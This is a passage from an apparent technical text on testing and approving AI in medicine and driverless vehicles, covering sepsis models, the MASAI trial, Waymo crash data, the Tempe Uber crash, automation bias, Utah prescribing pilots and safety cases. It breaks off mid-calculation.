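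In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to the summary in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

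Epic had reported much better performance, partly because it labeled sepsis cases differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so they learn little from a score that rises after the order.

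These results are now history, because Epic released a second version in 2022 with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, using scores from live operation. It did better than the original at every site. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it was able to score:

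| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out because the model could not score them reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The threshold column is the most useful for a hospital. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, even though both used the same product. This is a strong reason to test the product at each site before use.

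The results in the last column are lower still because they count patients the study excluded as missed cases. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Including them lowers the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that no alert could have helped them.

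Wong and colleagues also found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The study did not examine whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

### Silent running

Old records tend to be more complete than live ones. A laboratory result that arrived at noon may be recorded under the time the blood was drawn, 9 a.m., so a test on old records can give the model information that nobody had when it was needed. Silent running, also known as shadow mode, exposes such problems because the system has only the data that have arrived so far. It also shows how often data are missing, how long the system takes, and how many patients fall outside its intended group.

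*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. The tool ran in Britain's National Health Service without radiologists seeing its output, and the team compared the results afterwards. The team used the findings to configure the tool and prepare the safety case.

Silent running cannot show how people will respond to the output, such as whether a nurse will ignore a correct alert or a radiologist will trust a wrong one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy such systems, reports that silent trials also vary widely in their terminology and reporting, and that no formal guidance exists for them. A maker should therefore write down beforehand how long the silent period will last and which results would end the project.

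### The MASAI mammography trial

A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of software and staff. MASAI, run by Lund University in Sweden, is the largest completed trial of this kind for AI in cancer screening. In ordinary European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to a single radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

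Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be aggressive, and they are the failures that matter most in screening. The full results appeared in January 2026 in *The Lancet*, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with the underlying counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

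| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis had found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The MASAI trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although press coverage reported a 12% reduction. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to establish that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, in this case 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 fell just within that margin. The trial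 therefore supports the more modest but still valuable conclusion that radiologists can do much less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity rises whether or not finding the extra cancers helps the women. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other cancers would probably have surfaced at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case treatment was unnecessary. Only further screening rounds can distinguish the two cases.

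The result also doesn't automatically apply to other products, or even to newer versions of the same one. The trial took place in one country with fairly experienced radiologists, one type of mammography machine and version 1.7 of one program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. England is now starting a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

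### How many medical devices have had such tests

Very few AI devices have been tested in a trial like MASAI. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 to a registered clinical trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They found trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

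The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any not mentioned there. Other counts use looser definitions but give a similar picture. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 devices authorised up to 2023 and found that the summaries reported a randomised trial for six and prospective data for 53. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, describes a review of 903 devices in which 56% had some kind of clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. That figure is much higher because it includes tests on old records.

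Most medical devices reach the American market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which seldom requires a trial. Omitting a trial is defensible for software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, because comparing its results with expert measurements on good records covers most of what could go wrong. It is much harder to defend for an alert or a triage tool, whose benefit depends on how staff respond.

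### Simulators, tracks and roads

A maker of driverless vehicles starts from the scenarios in its hazard analysis and varies each one. A cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, has at least five variables, including the speed difference, the gap and the grip of the road. Ten values for each of five variables would give 100,000 combinations, far too many for a test track, so most of this testing takes place in simulation.

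The simplest form of simulation replays recorded sensor data to new software. This tests perception well but driving poorly, because the recorded cars cannot react if the new software brakes earlier than the old. A full simulator also generates the other road users, and the maker must then show that the simulated results resemble reality. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles assess a simulator's credibility by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. In practice, much of this assessment involves running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track and comparing the results.

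Suppose the shuttle's maker compares simulated and track runs for 40 cut-ins and finds that the simulator's figure for the smallest gap between the vehicles is wrong by up to 1.5 m. A simulated run in which the shuttle stops with 1 m to spare is then weak evidence that it would avoid a collision, and the maker should treat the run as a failure or repeat it on the track. Engineers must not have used any of the 40 track runs to tune the simulator. If all 40 took place on dry asphalt, they don't show how accurate the simulator is for wet roads.

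Braking is fairly easy to simulate, but camera images in fog are much harder. To check the simulated fog, the maker can film a dummy in real fog, recreate the scenes in the simulator and run the detector on both. If the detector misses the dummy in 20% of the real scenes and 5% of the simulated ones, the simulated fog is too easy, and thousands of successful simulated runs would overstate how well the detector works in real fog.

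| Evidence | What it is good for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of variations, including crashes too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors and road users behave like the simulated ones |
| Test track | Real brakes and sensors in chosen scenarios | Scenarios that nobody thought to choose |
| Public roads with a safety driver | Events that nobody planned | What would have happened if the driver had not intervened |
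| Driverless service | Actual crash and injury rates | Death rates, until the fleet has driven an enormous distance |

Makers often use the simulator again to estimate what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened, so a poor simulator can make the evidence from road tests less reliable too.

### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had roughly 1,020 crashes involving an injury over that distance, and Waymo had about 180, which is 82% fewer. For crashes involving a serious injury or a death, the figures were about 58 and 3, respectively.

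Waymo takes its own crash counts from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator, and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

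Waymo has a stake in the result, but several checks support it. The crash data are public and the method has passed peer review. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, which might explain some of the difference. However, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, compared Waymo's cars with recent models and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

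An independent study found a smaller benefit. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, analysed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate in Austin. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other. Both suggest a large overall benefit in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

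The baseline is average driving, which is easier to beat than competent and careful driving. A direct comparison with careful drivers is not possible because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. But even if careful drivers' injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would be about 64% lower than theirs.

Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers might be expected to cause three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance. As indirect evidence, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other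 driver. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator and cannot include any new kind of fatal crash that the software might cause.

The comparison also pools several years of software versions, so a recent fault would hardly affect the average. Waymo treats the figures as a check after release and uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. A company entering the market has no such record and must rely on the earlier kinds of evidence.

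### Learning assurance in aviation

To make up for the lack of traceable code in a trained network, EASA has developed learning assurance, which applies the discipline of conventional aviation software to the data and the training process. Consider a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot. The developer would take these steps:

1. Specify the conditions in which the system must work, such as types of runway, approach angles and visibility.
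2. Write requirements for the data, then collect and label images, and have someone independent check them.
3. Train the model, and record the settings so that the result is repeatable.
4. Test it on images it has never seen, including ones with glare, blur or a dirty lens.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because rounding its numbers to fit smaller hardware can change its output.
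6. Check the installed system against the original requirements.

EASA also expects a clear link from this work to the aircraft's overall safety assessment. That link is essential because careful training reduces mistakes but doesn't establish how many remain. A developer could follow every step and still be unable to show a failure rate close to the 10⁻⁹ that aviation requires for catastrophic failures. For the runway system, the safety assessment would have to assume a much higher error rate and rely on the pilot and other instruments to catch errors.

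EASA's rules for AI in aviation are not finished. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for three months of consultation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as part of a team. The proposal is a general framework, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

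ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, is a similar document for road vehicles. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains in detail how to handle a trained model. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a process for deriving the model's safety requirements, and treats a dataset as an engineered part with its own requirements, safety analysis and maintenance. It leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptable error rate.

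### How evidence misleads

Leakage occurs when information from the test gets into the training. Suppose the shuttle's developers film at ten frames a second and randomly put 80% of the frames into the training set and 20% into the test set. The frames immediately before and after a given test frame each have an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one of them is there is

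1 − 0.2² = 96%

When video frames from the same drive are split at random between the training and test sets, nearly every test image has an almost identical neighbour in the training set. The model can score very well by memorising the street, and do much worse on a new one. Splitting the data by route and day prevents this. Medical data have the same problem when scans of one patient are in both sets.

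The results of a sound test can also go out of date when the patient population changes. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the increase was reasonable, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses at the University of Michigan said they were getting too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

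Makers can also mislead themselves by using the same test to choose a version and to judge how good it is. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the sepsis alert, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tests them all on the same 200 cases. If the versions make their mistakes on different patients, the best will score about 85% by luck. The team needs a fresh set of cases to measure the chosen version's sensitivity.

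The choice of measure leaves just as much leeway. In the 2026 study of Epic's second model, the AUC at Michigan was 0.82 when the researchers scored each hospital visit once, but 0.72 when they scored every prediction made during the stay. Both figures are correct, but a vendor has reason to advertise the higher one. The MASAI researchers avoided this problem by setting the main outcome and the 20% margin in the trial's protocol, which mattered because the same data would have failed the test with a 15% margin.

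## Making human oversight work

Tests and trials leave some failures undiscovered, and makers often rely on a person to catch them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it sets no figure for how quickly or how often a person must succeed. "A human stays in charge" becomes a testable requirement once the maker has answered five questions:

- Who watches the system, and what else do they have to do?
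- What do they see, and when?
- How long do they have before harm becomes unavoidable?
- What can they do?
- What does the system do if they do nothing?

A tester could not fail any vehicle under the requirement "The operator shall supervise the vehicle," because it does not specify what the vehicle must do. A testable requirement would have the vehicle sound an alarm when the operator has looked away for two seconds, and stop if the operator does not look back within two more.

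### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

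| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, again outside the car's path | Still looking down |
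| 1.5 | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something new. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber knew that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, but it relied almost entirely on the operator to deal with the hazard.

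Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision needed a deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The operator got no alert when this pause began. If the car still could not avoid the collision after the pause, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

Besides the pause, the limits on braking were a problem. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

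The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo's product, but in a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

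The operator had been streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

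Uber had good reason to expect its operators to become complacent. In about ten months before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without any experience in safety management.

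The five questions show how little Uber's "human in charge" amounted to:

| Question | Uber's arrangement | A requirement that a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches? | One operator, who also recorded unusual events on a tablet | A second person shall record events, and the driver shall take a break after two hours |
| What do they see? | No alert when the software recognised the emergency | The car shall sound an alert when an object ahead changes classification twice within a second |
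| How long do they have? | 0.2 seconds after the alert | The alert shall sound at least 1.5 seconds before full braking has to begin |
| What can they do? | Steer, brake, accelerate or press a knob | Any of these actions shall give the driver full control within 0.1 seconds |
| What if they do nothing? | A gentle slowdown | The car shall brake as hard as its limits allow, even if it can only soften the impact |

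Uber adopted the measures in the first and last rows after the crash. The others are illustrations, and the alert in the second row might well sound too often to be useful.

### How long a person has

A person has to detect a hazard, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the car must start braking. As in the cut-in rule, the time available is the time to impact minus an allowance for braking. For a hazard at distance D, a speed v and a deceleration a, this is

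t = D/v − v/(2a)

In Tempe, the car came out of a curve 74 m before the point of impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had the woman in view from there. At 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s, and with the 9 m/s² that the brakes could deliver on that road, the driver had

74/19.7 − 19.7/(2 × 9) = 3.8 − 1.1 = 2.7 seconds

The NTSB gives a lower figure of 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracts all 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact. This is a cautious estimate, since a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would at full speed in the same time. Either figure leaves enough time for someone who reacts in 1.5 seconds, as the EU's rules for driverless vehicles assume other drivers do, but the operator looked up only one second before impact.

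A remote operator needs longer, because the video takes time to arrive and a screen gives a poorer sense of speed and distance. The split below is an assumption, and a maker would have to measure it with real operators:

| Step | Attentive driver | Remote operator watching one shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Video arrives | – | 0.3 s |
| Detect | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Understand | 0.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Decide | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
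| Act | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Command reaches the vehicle | – | 0.2 s |
| Total | 1.5 s | 4.5 s |

The shuttle bus from the earlier examples travels at up to 60 km/h and may run when visibility is only 100 m. At top speed, it would cover 75 m in those 4.5 seconds and another 35 m while braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Because it would need 110 m to stop, even an operator who never looked away could not be relied on to keep it from hitting an obstacle in the road.

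### What remote operators may do

The EU regulation is consistent with this arithmetic, because it bars remote operators from driving and gives them only tasks that can wait. Operators may request a stop, and the European Commission also lets them switch the driving system on or off, restart it, change the route and help passengers, but only if this is safe to do remotely. Once the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, they can also ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

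These tasks still need a time limit, because a shuttle waiting for help may be blocking a lane. Suppose that one operator looks after 20 shuttles, and that each needs help about once every two hours, for three minutes on average. The operator is then busy for half of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for a queue gives an average wait of

3 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3 minutes

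With 30 shuttles, the operator is busy three-quarters of the time and the average wait rises to nine minutes. A company that expands its fleet by half without hiring more operators would triple the wait. A requirement that "a remote operator is available" is too vague to prevent this. A better requirement would set a maximum wait and apply it during the busiest hour, or after a storm has stopped many shuttles at once.

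### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Clinicians usually have more time than drivers, but they can be too ready to accept a machine's advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for those with correct advice. All 44 had already had training in using AI, so training did not remove the problem.

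Experience seems to help people catch AI errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

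Explanations are another popular remedy. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested them with 457 American clinicians, whose accuracy without AI was 73%. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its output, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

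In all three experiments, the clinicians worked on test cases with no patient waiting, and the advice was wrong much more often than a good product's would be. The effect in practice could be smaller because the stakes are higher, or larger because rare errors breed complacency. Over-reliance also has to be set against the benefit of correct advice. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, 90% of the time when the AI is right, and 45% when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the doctor does better with it when

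0.9p + 0.45(1 − p) > 0.75

This gives p > 2/3. The same over-reliant doctor gains from a system that is right in 90% of cases and loses from one that is right in 60%.

A hospital most needs to know what share of an AI system's errors its staff catch. Airports measure something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A hospital could mix known errors into a set of old cases and require staff to reject, say, 80% of the errors. These should resemble the ones the system actually makes, because staff will easily catch absurd ones.

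### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Over-reliance can also affect how people work when the AI is off. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight such growths. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

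| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

But the study was observational, so the fall may have other causes. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed. Skill loss also doesn't easily explain the last row of the table, because AI normally raises detection, yet doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. Something that affected both groups, such as workload or the mix of patients, may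 therefore account for part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, although attention could change that quickly.

The study is a good reason to look for skill loss but doesn't establish how common it is. A randomised study could settle this by giving AI to some doctors and not others, then testing both groups without it. Meanwhile, a hospital that expects staff to take over when a system fails should schedule regular sessions without AI and set a minimum detection rate for those sessions. The hospital is also partly responsible for training staff, but training alone would not reveal a decline in skill.

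### Utah's staged approach to prescribing

Utah is testing whether human review can shrink as evidence builds up. Its pilot with Nolla Health, a company whose app prescribes acne treatments to adults, began on 5 October 2026 and will run for a year. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out, for the first 100 patients.
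2. The AI issues prescriptions itself for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day.
3. A doctor reviews a sample every week.

The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, all of which patients apply to the skin. It does not handle severe acne.

Suppose that each patient gets one prescription and that the doctors find no errors. The rule of three then gives these 95% upper bounds on the true error rate:

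| Prescriptions with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0%, or 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |

Even if the first stage had no errors, the true error rate could still be one wrong prescription for every 33 patients. That may be tolerable for mild acne, where a wrong prescription usually means irritated skin or a treatment that does not work. It would be far too high for blood thinners or insulin.

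The bounds also assume that the doctors catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the bound rises to about 4.3% after 100 prescriptions and about 0.9% after 500. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that a doctor who sees the AI's choice first may simply agree with it, so for some patients the doctor should choose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

A perfect record is unlikely. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, there would be about four disagreements in the first 100 patients on average, and the chance of none would be less than 2%. Some disagreements only reflect a preference between two reasonable treatments, so the rule for moving to the next stage has to define an error and set the maximum number allowed.

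Utah has set such a rule for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Even if Legion passes, its true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7% after the first group and 1.6% after the second. Setting such limits in advance is still much better than having none.

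Sampling in the last stage protects few individual patients. If a doctor checks one prescription in ten, about ten wrong ones will go out for each one the doctor sees. Suppose an AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, the doctor checks 20, and a software update raises the error rate to 2%. The weekly sample has only a 33% chance of containing an error, so the problem would typically go unnoticed for about three weeks, and about 12 patients would receive the wrong treatment in that time. A maker should therefore return to full review after any significant update.

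There is also a commercial reason to move through the stages quickly. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month, which would not pay for much of a doctor's time.

### Safety check or scapegoat

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which AI from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, with renewals reviewed in advance for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, by Stanford Health Policy. Officials refused the board's request in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot already met the standard of care because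 a doctor was still approving every renewal.

Doctors' organisations also believe that human review protects patients. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that any clinical decision without appropriate oversight by a doctor puts patients at risk, because medicine needs judgement, context and accountability. A doctor may know that a patient tends to stop taking tablets, or notice that the patient's answers are inconsistent. Review also produces data. In a status report about three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and had rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk".

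Critics of human oversight reply that it often protects the company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human overseer in such cases a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Uber's fatal self-driving crash in Tempe fits her description quite well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She did neglect her job, and an attentive driver could probably have stopped. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

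Which side is right about a particular system depends largely on how many errors the reviewer catches. If an AI makes errors in 3% of cases and the reviewer catches 70% of them, errors remain in 0.9% of cases. If the reviewer has 20 seconds per case and catches only 10%, errors remain in 2.7%, and the main effect of the review is to make a doctor responsible for them. A maker should have to measure the catch rate under normal workload before it can count human review as a safeguard in its safety calculations.

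Contracts can at least keep responsibility with the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from excluding liability in its terms of service for harm caused by the AI's outputs. That gives Nolla a financial reason to care whether the review works.

### When an automatic safe stop is better

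An automatic stop is the better requirement when a person would have too little time to act, when the system can detect the problem without help, and when stopping is safer than carrying on. Emergency braking in Tempe met all three conditions by the last second or so. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, combines an automatic stop with human control. The car signals the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond within about ten seconds, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

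The same approach suits monitoring test drivers. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. This is much better than recordings that nobody watches, but a driver can ignore a chime. A stricter rule would require the car to slow down and stop.

Unnecessary stops are also risky. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not state how many followed sudden braking, but a car that often stops unnecessarily is likely to be hit more often. The maker should therefore set a limit on false stops as well as missed ones.

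For a prescribing system, stopping means issuing no prescription and referring the patient to a doctor. Doctronic's system must do this when a case is complex or the information conflicts, and Legion's must do it when there are signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. A day's delay in starting an acne cream does no harm, but it might harm someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets. A renewal system therefore also needs a limit on how long a referred patient waits, and perhaps a rule that allows a few days' supply in the meantime.

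## Making the safety case and getting approval

By this stage, the shuttle's maker has requirements, an acceptance criterion, test results and a plan for human oversight. Different teams have usually written these up in separate documents, and a regulator cannot tell from test reports alone whether the shuttle is safe enough, so the maker connects all of this material in a safety case. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence".

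A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses no more than one car in 1,000". Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and makers tend to neglect this part. For example, 3,000 test runs without a failure only weakly support the claim about the detector if they all took place on a dry track. The makers have to explain why the runs resemble the shuttle's route.

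### A safety case for one hazard

Take the hazard that the shuttle is too close to another road user for its speed, and the case of a car cutting in. The shuttle has learned driving software and, as a backup, a radar guard that can brake without it. A small safety case might look like this, leaving brake failures to a separate part of the case:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Of the cut-ins that the shuttle must avoid, no more than one in a million ends in a crash because it failed to brake in time |
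| Claim 1 | The learned software brakes in time in at least 999 of 1,000 cut-ins |
| Evidence for claim 1 | 3,000 independent test cut-ins across the operating conditions, with the guard switched off and no failures |
| Claim 2 | The radar guard brakes in time in at least 999 of 1,000 cut-ins |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Another 3,000 test cut-ins, with the learned software switched off and no failures |
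| Argument | A crash requires both to fail. They use different sensors, so the probability is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million |

A reviewer might ask about heavy rain, which blurs the camera's image and can also weaken the radar signal. Suppose that 5% of cut-ins happen in heavy rain, and that each system fails in 1% of those and 0.052% of the rest. Each still fails in just under one cut-in in 1,000 overall, so claims 1 and 2 are true. But the probability that both fail is

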